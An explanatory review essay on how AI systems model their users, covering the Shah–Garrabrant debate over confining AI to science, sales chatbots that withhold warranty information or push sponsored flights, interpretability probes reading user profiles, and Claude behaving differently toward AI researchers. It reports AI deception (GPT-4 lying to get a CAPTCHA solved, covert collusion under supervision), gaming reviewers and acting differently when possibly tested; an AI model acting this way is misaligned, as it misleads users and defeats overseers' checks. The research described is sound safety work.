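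That was Shah's main concession, and he said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. It doesn't settle the argument in Garrabrant's favor, because giving up feedback on reasoning has its own risk. Shah had little enthusiasm for methods like iterated amplification without that feedback. Garrabrant wanted to explore science systems that learn without it, but he acknowledged that a system that learns to reason by trial and error, with nobody checking its steps, may reason in ways people can't understand. Overseers have to choose between accepting that risk and correcting the system's reasoning, which teaches it about them.

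Shah also granted that a science system ignorant of people would probably be the safer choice while it was only somewhat smarter than people, because it could hardly wait for the right moment to turn on its makers without some idea of how they would react. He was "way more scared" of such a system if it were much more capable. If it had goals, it would probably want resources and so have a reason to study the outside world and the people in it, and it might learn what it needed very quickly. A system trained with human oversight might at least have learned to want to help. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever, since people will at some point want AI to act on their values.

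Garrabrant had suggested that AI development would look more like his proposal if nobody had ever worried about safety. Shah replied that developers would have turned to human feedback anyway because it is so much easier than writing down a goal, and Garrabrant said Shah was probably right. Garrabrant also withdrew the suggestion that systems that model people are riskier on average, and now claimed only that the risks differ in kind and that researchers should look into both. Shah still wouldn't have put resources into the idea. He thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

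Shah had made a more basic objection in his comments on the 2019 post. A useful system has to find the behavior people want among an enormous number of possible behaviors. If there are 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) of them, picking one takes 20 bits of information, because each bit halves the number that remain. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" might supply three bits, which leaves 131,072 possibilities. Most of the other 17 bits would have to come from information about what people want, so a system that has them already contains a good deal of information about people, and withholding them makes the system less useful.

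Shah suggested that people might accept that loss under an international agreement not to build the more useful kind of system, or if a single developer were so far ahead that its first AGI could help it prevent everyone else from building dangerous ones. But that AGI would have to help without predicting how anyone would respond, so people would have to devise the plan and use the system only for particular technologies. Shah thought this very unlikely to work, though he admitted he was relying mostly on intuition.

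### An AI confined to science and engineering

In the most concrete version of the proposal, often called STEM AI, developers would train a system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal activity to check that it isn't modeling other subjects. The system might design materials or work out how proteins fold. Without information about people, it would be much worse at tricking them.

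Two DeepMind systems are partial precedents. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Shah cited AlphaFold as proof that a machine can do some excellent science without modeling people. He doubted that this would extend to scientific reasoning in general, because learning to reason from scratch would take something like evolution, and learning it from people is far easier.

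Garrabrant's hopes rested on three claims: that developers can build such a system, that it would be safer, and that science alone could do enough to get the world past the dangerous period. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each. Because all three claims must hold, small differences compound. Neither man gave probabilities, but as an invented example, three independent claims with a probability of 0.5 each have a 0.125 probability of all being true. At 0.4 each, the figure is 0.064, about half as much. Garrabrant didn't think the plan was likely to work either, but he had the same doubt about every plan.

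Kumar and Garrabrant listed the difficulties themselves in 2019, and the transit example illustrates most of them. People will ride the trains, so even stating the problem involves facts about people. The planners could try to write down everything they care about, but people who do this always leave something out, and the planners might forget to mention that nobody wants a line through the cemetery. The current solution is to have the machine work out what they meant, which requires a model of people. A rival system that models people may also do the job better.

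Even problems with no obvious connection to people can reveal something about them, because a puzzle contains clues about whoever wrote it. Solving such problems also doesn't by itself make the world better. If a machine can prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, somebody still has to decide how to use that ability.

Other difficulties came up later. A confined system might write another program that isn't confined. It also couldn't help with research on making AI serve people, since its safety depends on never thinking about them. The world could end up with much more powerful technology and no better idea of how to build the next AI safely. Garrabrant suggested that a confined system might invent brain-scanning technology, so that people could run trusted human minds on fast computers and have them work on the problem. He called this a silly plan and offered it only to show that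 the idea wasn't impossible in principle.

### After training on human text

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They thought human modeling was worth doing either very well or not at all, so developers should choose early. Developers of general assistants have chosen human modeling by training their models on huge amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings. The proposal to avoid human models has come too late for these systems, unless someone can remove the ability from a trained model.

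*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers a weaker option, which is to hide particular facts about people from the AI. An AI trained to answer questions might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to say what a person would say, even when the person would be wrong. Answering honestly might be easier to learn than imitating people if the AI knew too little about them to predict their answers.

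Christiano doubts that this would work. Anything people make reveals something about how they think, and the correct answers used in training reveal how they see the world. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hoping that nobody finds out how it works. In this case, the AI that mustn't find out keeps getting smarter. Developers would also struggle to confirm that they had kept the AI from learning about people. They could train a second program to extract facts about people from the AI's internal activity, and train the AI to prevent this. But the second program might learn the facts for itself and only appear to have extracted them. If developers made it too weak to do that, the AI might learn to disguise the facts. Christiano would rather find methods that work even when an AI understands people well.

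The proposal still makes sense for specialized tools. A company that wants better computer chips can train a system on circuit layouts and physical simulations, and it loses little by leaving out data about people. Shah himself favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But if the company uses a general language model to design its chips, it gets a system that also models people, even though the task doesn't require it.

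Garrabrant's line might still be of some use there. While a general model is laying out a circuit, overseers could treat thoughts about who will review the layout as a warning sign. They would have to allow some thinking about people, because the model needs to interpret the engineer's instructions, so the sign would be less clear than in a system that knew nothing about anyone. The sign's usefulness would also depend on how well overseers can read such thoughts and on whether models use what they know about people to anticipate checks.

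The audit argument still holds, because it applies to any system that has learned what its reviewers like, and developers now train assistants on those preferences. Developers therefore have a reason to add checks that don't depend on human approval. In the transit example, 90 good designs and 450 bad ones got past the reviewers. A second panel with the same tastes might pass all 540. Suppose the city instead runs them through a traffic simulation that passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, regardless of how they look to people. That leaves 81 good designs and 45 bad ones, so a design that passes both checks is good 64% of the time, up from 17%. The gain lasts only as long as the system hasn't also learned the simulation's weaknesses.

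## The view that purpose and control matter more than the ability

The third view treats the ability to model users as neutral, while people who want to advance it and people who want to keep it out of powerful systems both focus on the ability itself. A more accurate user model makes a system better at pursuing whatever objective it already has. Whether the user benefits depends on that objective, on who controls the user model, and on the system's task. As Shah pointed out, the task also largely determines how much the system needs to model people.

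### One estimate, two objectives

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a shop's chatbot sells washing machines and can also offer an extended warranty. The warranty duplicates cover that every customer already has from the manufacturer, and a quarter of customers know this. The chatbot can mention the existing cover or not.

A chatbot whose objective is to help gains 10 by telling someone who didn't know. It loses 1 by telling someone who did, because it wastes her time. If it can't tell the two kinds of customer apart, it does best by telling everyone:

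0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1 = 7.25

With perfect knowledge of each customer, it tells only those who don't know:

0.75 × 10 = 7.5

A chatbot whose objective is to sell earns 100 per warranty. A customer who doesn't know about her cover buys with a probability of 0.6 if the chatbot keeps quiet. One who does know buys with a probability of 0.1. Anyone the chatbot tells openly buys with a probability of 0.15, which is slightly better than 0.1 because candor wins some trust from people who knew already. If this chatbot can't tell customers apart, it keeps quiet with everyone, since telling everyone would earn only 15:

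0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5

With perfect knowledge, it keeps quiet with those who don't know and is candid with those who do:

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 15 = 48.75

Both chatbots have the same estimate of each customer. The helper uses it to give information to the customers who need it, while the seller uses it to withhold the information from those customers and tell only the others.

How many customers end up with a useless warranty depends mostly on whether the assistant's objective is to help or to sell. Of every 100 customers, 15 buy one from a helper with no user model, and about 14 from a helper with a perfect one. About 48 buy one from a seller with no user model, and about 49 from a seller with a perfect one.

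With other numbers, the user model matters much more. If only 5% of customers don't know about their cover, a seller that can't tell customers apart earns more by being candid with everyone (15 per customer) than by keeping quiet (12.5). With a perfect user model, it can keep quiet with just that 5% and earn 17.25. A helper with no user model would say nothing to anyone, because telling everyone would waste more time than it was worth, but with a perfect one it would tell exactly the 5%. The user model therefore changes whether those customers hear about their cover, and the objective determines whether they start or stop hearing about it.

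### Changing the instruction and keeping the model

Experiments on chatbots that sell things come fairly close to changing only the chatbot's objective. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each choose one to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the same five language models were instructed to persuade, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, with no significant differences among the models. But the comparison didn't vary how much the chatbots knew about each reader, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect depended on a user model.

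A user model seems to play a part in a test by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them, without ordering them, to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost much more than the alternative. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 48.6% of the time to customers who seemed poor. The difference could reflect consideration for poorer customers or overcharging of wealthier ones.

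In another of their tests, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. When the models reasoned before answering, Google's Gemini 3 Pro brought up a sponsored alternative with 93% of well-off customers and 66% of poor ones. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick did so with 31% of well-off customers and 53% of poor ones. The models had the same instructions and the same clues about the customer, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

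Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. If purpose matters more than ability, it has to be the purpose a system acts on, which a company can't determine by reading its own instructions.

### What Street and Nguyen argue and what they can cite

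*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) contains the fullest statement of the idea that the ability can help or harm. Street, a researcher at Google, concludes that inaccurate theory of mind is a risk in itself, while accurate theory of mind can bring risks or opportunities depending on the context.

One of the opportunities is to infer what a user means by a request like "Help me file my tax return". The user might want to find an adviser, complete the form alone or learn how taxes work, and a system that can tell which will give a better answer. If the system can also act, a wrong inference could do real damage, such as sending a resignation email because a user complained about their boss. An accurate inference can also work against the user. Someone who wants to vote for the candidate who would do most for their community may still prefer answers that don't challenge their political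 biases. A system that predicts this preference can please them now but make them less likely to choose that candidate.

Most of this argument is based on what theory of mind does among people, and Street cites little data on language models. One experiment found that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable. GPT-4 told a person that it had a visual impairment so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) for it. In a survey of 300 Americans, 67% attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, but this measures what people think of the chatbot, not what it infers about them. Street also cites a press report of a man who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but a single case can't show what part theory of mind played.

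Street's paper takes its evidence on competition and cooperation from people and from much simpler programs. Children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but the ringleaders among school bullies have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. In a simulated negotiation, programs scored higher when they reasoned through more levels of belief, up to five ("I think that you think" has two). An assistant that can do this might help its user get a better deal and leave the other negotiator with a worse one.

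Nguyen reviews more evidence on language models but concentrates on the dangers. Models can infer a writer's age, gender, education and social class from text, even after an anonymizing tool has processed it. Under pressure, they can strategically deceive their users. Models working together can hide information in their messages to collude under supervision. In war games, many models escalated conflicts unpredictably, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes.

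Those results are real, but the claim that better theory of mind would make matters worse rests mostly on argument, and Nguyen hedges it with "might" and "could". The survey describes no experiment that improved only a model's theory of mind and then found more harm. It also reports that AI players consistently beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, despite having difficulty with deception and persuasion, which suggests that some of the danger has other causes.

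The missing experiment would help test whether the ability is neutral. Researchers could train one copy of a model to predict people better, then compare it with the original on the same mix of helpful and exploitative tasks. If the trained copy improved equally on both kinds of task, that would support the third view. If it started deceiving people without being told to, that would strengthen the second view.

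### Tutors and agents on the same model

Supporters of the first view hope to advance user modeling ahead of other abilities. This is an example of differential development, which means advancing protective or beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones. It works best when the technologies are separate, such as vaccines and missiles. But a tutor and an agent that works alone for hours are often the same general model with different instructions and tools. If developers train the model to detect what a student has misunderstood about fractions, the agent may get better at detecting what its supervisor has misunderstood about its work.

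Google's tutoring models are an example of training for one use carrying over to others. Google introduced LearnLM as a family of models tuned for teaching, and reported that it explained concepts at an appropriate level and adapted to the learner's abilities. According to Google's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*, Google began "infusing LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5" in 2025. Gemini is Google's general model, so whatever LearnLM had learned from tutoring training became part of a model that also writes code and does office tasks.

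This doesn't prove that Gemini's agents became better at modeling people. The technical report *LearnLM* (2024) describes training examples that included an instruction describing the teaching behavior a teacher or developer wanted. The model learned to follow such instructions, so it may have learned mainly how to behave when someone asks for a tutor. To find out, developers would have to test versions of a model with and without the tutoring training, using agent tasks that require predicting what a person knows or will notice.

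If the skill does carry over, the second view also has a problem. A developer who wants agents that can't model people would have to build them on a different model from the tutor's, which would lose much of the saving that makes general models attractive. Stopping work on tutors wouldn't be enough either, since the skill could come from any other training that involves understanding what people mean.

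### What a company can withhold

A good deal of user modeling happens outside the model, in the product built around it. That product includes the memory file, the customer's purchase history, the instructions and the screen that shows her what the company has stored. A company can decide on each of these separately for every product. It could give its tutor a record of every mistake a student made last year, but give its coding agent only the code.

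The developer can't do the same with the implicit user model that forms during a conversation. The ability to form one is in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and every product that runs on the model uses the same weights, even a coding agent with no memory of its user. When anyone can download the weights, the developer doesn't control the product either. Whoever downloads the model gets the ability and can attach any store of profiles to it.

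Product rules can therefore control much of what a system knows but very little of what it can infer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes a similar division when it compares advertising policies by product rather than by company or model. It found paid advertising in some assistants and explicit promises to stay free of ads in others. Its entry for Meta AI lists a shopping mode and ad personalization across the company's apps. Someone may not mind an assistant guessing that she is short of money while it helps with her budget, but mind very much if that guess decides which loans she sees advertised elsewhere.

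### Who gains more from a neutral ability

An ability can be neutral in principle and still help one side more than the other. In the warranty example, a perfect user model was worth 1.25 per customer to the seller and 0.25 to the helper. If both figures are in dollars and the user model costs 50 cents per customer, the seller will build one and the helper won't. The gap is wider if the seller's assistant is unscrupulous, because it can use a user model in every way an honest assistant can and also to frighten customers into buying.

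A related problem, suggested by research on children, is that good behavior sometimes depends on being unable to behave badly. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) describes three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) describe the task as a game of hide-and-seek in which the children gained by fooling the experimenter about where a sticker was. One group was taught about mental states and a comparison group about physical concepts. The first group began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Presumably these children had wanted the sticker all along, and the training gave them the means to keep it.

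Defenders of the third view can answer that the game rewarded lying. Gao, Chen and Huang note that theory of mind is also associated with helpful behavior and popularity, although an association is weaker evidence than a training experiment. The experiment still poses a problem for the third view, because if an AI system has a bad objective that is harmless only because the system can't predict people, improving its user model will make that objective harmful, even though nobody has changed the system's purpose.

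Supporters of this view reply that the gains are unequal because of incentives, which people can change. If a law let customers cancel duplicate warranties for a full refund, and they did, the seller would earn nothing from those sales and gain nothing from modeling the user. The ability also costs less once general models come with it built in, so a helper that wouldn't have paid 50 cents for it gets it anyway. A user can sometimes change the task herself. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which reran the experiments by Wu and colleagues on twelve models, found that a short request from the user removed the bias toward sponsored products in all of them, except for harmful products, where a comparison with rival offers doesn't protect her.

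The same objective can also lead a platform to help or harm users, depending on which is more profitable. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a working paper later published as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, describes a platform that seeks only profit and users who learn slowly how good its products are. Some products are "glossy", meaning that they seem better than they are for a while, and the platform can tell which ones from its data. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform can't exploit it for long, so it uses its data to help users, and they benefit from better AI. If the gloss lasts, manipulation is profitable and users lose, and they lose more when the platform has more products to choose from.

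Warranties are among the glossiest products, because a buyer learns that hers was useless only when the machine breaks, if at all. The working paper considers telling users about manipulation, limiting the size of platforms and restricting price discrimination, but says that information alone probably wouldn't change behavior much. It adds that regulators would struggle to write good rules without access to the platform's detailed information. In the warranty example, they would need to know which customers the chatbot had classified as unaware of their cover, because a transcript that never mentions the cover looks the same whether the chatbot left it out to save the customer time or to keep her from learning about it.

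## Do language models hold a user model that shapes what they do?

A language model could give beginners simple answers without estimating anything about them. Models learn to continue text, and a simple answer usually follows text that sounds like a beginner's question, so a model could just be matching one style of writing with another. In that case, a regulator who wanted to know how a chatbot had classified its customers would find no classification to examine. To show that a model has an implicit user model, researchers would need to find an estimate of the person in its internal activity that doesn't merely reflect the person's wording, and show that changing the estimate changes how the model responds.

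### Predicting people without adapting to them

Sceptics can point to models' results on theory-of-mind tests. Language models often match people on stories like the one about Sally and her marble. But *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers found that models failed after simple changes to such tests. For example, if Anne's box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble when she comes back, so she will look in the box. A system that has only learned how the story usually ends will still answer "the basket".

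*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticizes most tests more broadly for measuring only whether a model can predict someone's behavior (literal theory of mind), not whether it can adapt to that behavior (functional theory of mind). People reason fairly consistently, so someone who can say where Sally will look can probably also use that knowledge, for instance to warn her. Language models are much less consistent, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of what they will do with it. In the paper's experiments, many open models adapted poorly even to partners with very simple strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a model might correctly predict that a partner who always plays rock will play rock again, and then play scissors, which loses. An assistant with the same weakness could correctly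 identify a user as a beginner when asked and still answer her in jargon.

Newer results are more favorable to the models. Sohail and colleagues had models from four families play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that accounted for how the employee was likely to react to it. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned average payoffs of 18.5, 18.0 and 14.2, all well below what the 67 people who played the same game earned. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, earned 26.6, about as much as the people did.

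The researchers then asked the three weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's payoff rose to 27.8, also level with the human players, and its predictions were better than chance. It seems that GPT-4.1 could already predict the employer but didn't use that ability until the prompt made it, which is the gap that *Position* describes. Gemini's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Something other than better prediction must have helped it, perhaps switching between moves more often, which was associated with higher payoffs across the groups.

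In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than human players. The researchers collected these results in 2025, so functional theory of mind was within reach of the best models by then. But in a game, a model has a complete record of its opponent's moves and a clear score, which an assistant rarely gets from a user. Researchers also have to look inside the model to tell whether it holds an estimate of its opponent or has found a good rule for picking moves, because it could win either way.

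### Finding a profile inside a chatbot

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta with 13 billion weights. They found no suitable collection of conversations with users whose characteristics were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, giving each imaginary user an age group, a gender, a level of education or a socioeconomic status. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to guess these labels. It matched 88% of the age labels, 93% of the gender labels and 95% of the socioeconomic labels, but it usually couldn't tell a user's education unless the user had stated it.

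They then gave each conversation to Llama-2-Chat and added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". At the point where the model would add the next word, the activity in one of its layers is a list of 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64. Training finds the weights that best separate these users from everyone else. On conversations held back from training, the probes identified the correct age group 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%.

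Chen and colleagues tested whether the model used this information. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice. As it answered, they added numbers to its internal activity to push it toward one value of the attribute the first time and a contrasting value the second. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the two kinds of user between 93% and 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot had originally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After an edit toward low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

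These edits used a second set of probes, trained on the activity at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. The second set read the attributes slightly less accurately than the first (91% to 96%), but its edits worked more often than those based on the first set, which succeeded 80% to 93% of the time. A probe's accuracy in reading an attribute is therefore a poor measure of how much the model uses that attribute.

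Chen and colleagues also built a chat window with a panel that showed users the model's current profile of them, with a confidence level for each guess, and let them change it. Nineteen people used it to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The users were real rather than role-played, but the sample was small and most were students or researchers.

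Some of the wrong guesses were revealing. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the panel showed him as female, although he hadn't mentioned his gender. The probe was wrong about him but right about how the chatbot was treating him. When he set his socioeconomic status toward "low" and asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, the chatbot planned eight days. Three people found that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings for them didn't match her profile. Five people found it uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy, but most wanted the panel to be there. (Whether a panel like this protects users is a separate question.)

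A follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, reports finding similar user models in several open chatbots.

### How much the words give away

When someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. Viegas (2024), one of the researchers behind the dashboard, pointed out in a talk that the probe might be detecting the model's estimate of the user, or only the mention of a Rolls-Royce.

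Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far words alone could explain the probes' success. Garg, an independent researcher, trained simple classifiers on the role-played conversations without using any language model. These classifiers count short runs of letters and words. One of them might learn, for instance, that "my grandchildren" appears mostly in conversations with older users. The published probes did hardly any better:

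| Attribute | Accuracy of random guessing | Accuracy from wording alone, per Garg | Accuracy of the probes by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

All the differences are within the margin of error. The classifiers scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the users' messages alone, so they didn't need the chatbot's replies.

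Chen and colleagues argued that their probes weren't simply picking up the conversation's text, because accuracy generally increased in the model's later layers. But those layers might just hold the same information about the words in a form that is easier to extract with a weighted sum.

Garg doesn't conclude that the model has no user model. The role-playing models had instructions to write conversations that reflected the attribute, so the wording was bound to reveal it, and a probe had almost no chance to show anything beyond what the wording did.

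A better test would make the wording less useful. Garg gives the example of other researchers who studied whether models represent truth. They trained probes on true and false statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the first set scored 0.49 on the second, no better than chance. The probes scored 0.97, so the model's activity must have contained information about truth that the classifier couldn't get from the wording.

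Garg ran a similar test for user attributes, training the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and testing them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. These lower scores leave more room for a probe to do better, especially on gender, which could show that it detects something beyond wording. However, Garg's comparison has no published probe scores for this test.

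The reanalysis also doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probes detect, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from the edits. But a sceptic could argue that pushing the model's activity toward "low socioeconomic status" might just make words like "budget" and "cheap" more likely, and that a chatbot writing about budget travel may leave out direct flights without having formed any view of who is asking. To address this, researchers need to compare their edits with others of the same size and check what else the edits change.

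### What the model takes the user to be

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on what was true of the imaginary user, but a model acts on what it has inferred, which may be wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a model's "revealed beliefs", which they infer from its answers to follow-up questions. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, its revealed belief is that the user is French.

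Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained a "decoder" to report a model's beliefs about its user. The decoder is a copy of the model under study that receives the model's internal activity and answers questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They built decoders for two open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

One of their tests used real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. The decoder for the 8B model matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time and the survey 61% of the time, so it tracked the model's belief better than the person's stated gender. When asked directly, the 8B model gave the stated gender 56% of the time. The 70B model's decoder matched the survey only 47% of the time, which is about chance, but direct questions did much worse (26% or 6%, depending on their form).

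The researchers also found small groups of neurons in the 8B model that affect which country it associates with the user. When they turned up 14 neurons linked to France, the model became more likely to name France as the user's country in a mock biography. The decoder's answers shifted in a similar way, although it had not been trained on such edits. This makes it more plausible that the decoder reads something the model uses. But other edits again showed that a decoder can read information that has little effect on the model's behavior. Decoders that received activity from a single middle layer often read attributes as accurately as decoders that received every layer, but edits made through them changed the model's behavior much less.

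### Passing the user through 128 numbers

Holmov and colleagues (September 2026) designed belief self-distillation, a method that trains for reading and editing at the same time. Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce another's answers. In this method, both models are copies of the same model, and the training changes neither.

A user might ask for ideas for a week in Portugal and mention hostels and night buses. The researchers first show the model this conversation and ask a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. They repeat the question with different wordings and option orders, then average the model's probabilities for each answer. The result might be 70% low, 25% middle and 5% high. They do the same for 12 other attributes, including education, emotional state, trust in AI and intent.

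Then they set up the two copies. The first reads the conversation but not the question about income. A small grid of adjustable numbers, A, compresses its internal activity, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, into just 128. The second copy sees only the question, and another grid, B, adds the 128 numbers to its activity. If h is the first copy's activity and s is the second's, the method computes

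v = Ah

and changes s to

s + Bv

where v is the list of 128 numbers. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers come as close as possible to 70%, 25% and 5%. The second copy never sees the hostels or the night buses, so anything it knows about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

The researchers read the user model by training simple probes on these numbers. The probes recover the model's inferences about the user almost as accurately as probes that receive all the original activity. To edit the user model, the researchers average the 128 numbers over users the model classifies as low-income and again over users it classifies as high-income, then add the difference between the averages to the model's activity through B.

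For Llama-3.1-8B, they made 4,300 such edits across all the attributes. The model changed its answer about the user to the intended one in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for edits computed in the ordinary way, from the full activity, and 13% for edits of the same size in a random direction. The result can't be due just to disturbing the model, because the random edits disturbed it as much. The advantage over ordinary edits was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen was also easily disturbed, with random edits alone changing 27% of its answers.

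On average, an edit to one attribute of Llama's user also changed 37% of its answers about the other attributes. Some spillover is reasonable, since anyone who learned that a user was a schoolchild would also revise their guess about the user's income. But when an edit to gender also changes the inferred mood, it's hard to tell which of the two changed the reply. The test also used the same sort of multiple-choice questions as the training, so it shows that the edits change what the model says about its user, but not whether they change how it treats the user. Holmov and colleagues do give a few examples from ordinary writing, in which an edit changed a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story.

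Their method also shows that planted clues can be misleading. They wrote 15,000 prompts that each began with a statement or hint about the user, and trained probes on the activity these produced in Llama. The probes had a macro-F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, counts every category equally, and has a maximum of 1.) The score fell to 0.43 when the researchers tested the probes on what the model had inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on that test and 0.72 on the planted clues. A probe trained on statements like "I'm a retired teacher" may therefore be detecting the statement more than the model's view of the person. A little over half the conversations in the data were adversarial prompts from a research collection, so the test was only partly natural. The drop is still large, and it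 was about as large in the other two models.

It is also unclear whether a model has a single view of its user. Holmov and colleagues found that when their three models have little information about a user, the models assume the user is a middle-income European man with good intentions, though they are confident only about the intentions. Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, and the main character was nearly always female. Both teams studied the 8B version, whose assumption about gender seems to depend on how someone asks, so it may have several loosely connected tendencies rather than one stored profile.

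Comparisons between models suggest that they still share some structure. Holmov and colleagues took the 128 numbers from one model, converted them with a single fixed rotation and inserted them into another. When the two models' inferences about a user had differed, the second model's changed to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This doesn't prove that the models represent people in the same way, because they may have learned the same word associations from similar training text.

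### Judging intent as part of a safeguard

Holmov and colleagues also found that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the intent it attributes to the user, even when the request stays the same. The user model is therefore part of the safeguard against harmful help. A question about which medicines are dangerous to combine could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning to hurt a relative. A system that could not infer intent would have to treat all three alike, so it would either refuse the nurse and the parent or help the person planning harm.

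Removing a system's ability to model its users could also remove some of its caution, which is a problem for people who want to keep models of people out of powerful systems. Supporters of user modeling have a problem too, because a safeguard that relies on a guess about the user will fail when the guess is wrong. Holmov and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms should keep working even then. They tested refusals only in Llama-3.1-8B, so the finding may not hold to the same degree for the larger models that most people use.

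### Acting on knowledge they don't mention

Chen and colleagues' chatbot didn't disclose when it had inferred that a user was poor or female. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which might reveal such assumptions. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), another Transluce project, tested whether that reasoning does reveal them.

Researchers gave Claude the name, email address and professional background of a supposed user, as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can. The 280 identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude then did tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference. In one, it chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In others,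 it estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question or graded another answer out of 10.

Claude's confidence in its own behavior was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. These effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The invented colleagues produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so employers account for only part of the effect. Some individuals had a much larger effect. Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Zhong and colleagues doubt that anyone trained the models to treat particular people differently.

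An automated judge found that Claude mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials, though the researchers could see only summaries of these Claude models' reasoning. Most of the drop in confidence remained when they turned reasoning off, so who the user is can influence the model even when it writes nothing about them.

Claude's confidence also fell when the researchers stated an unknown user's expertise instead of giving a famous name, saying that the person tested Claude for misaligned behavior. But Claude mentioned the user or the possibility of a test much more often in its reasoning than it did with famous names. When Claude answered without reasoning, these shifts shrank far more than those produced by famous names. Someone reading a model's reasoning might therefore notice the influence of a job description but miss that of a name.

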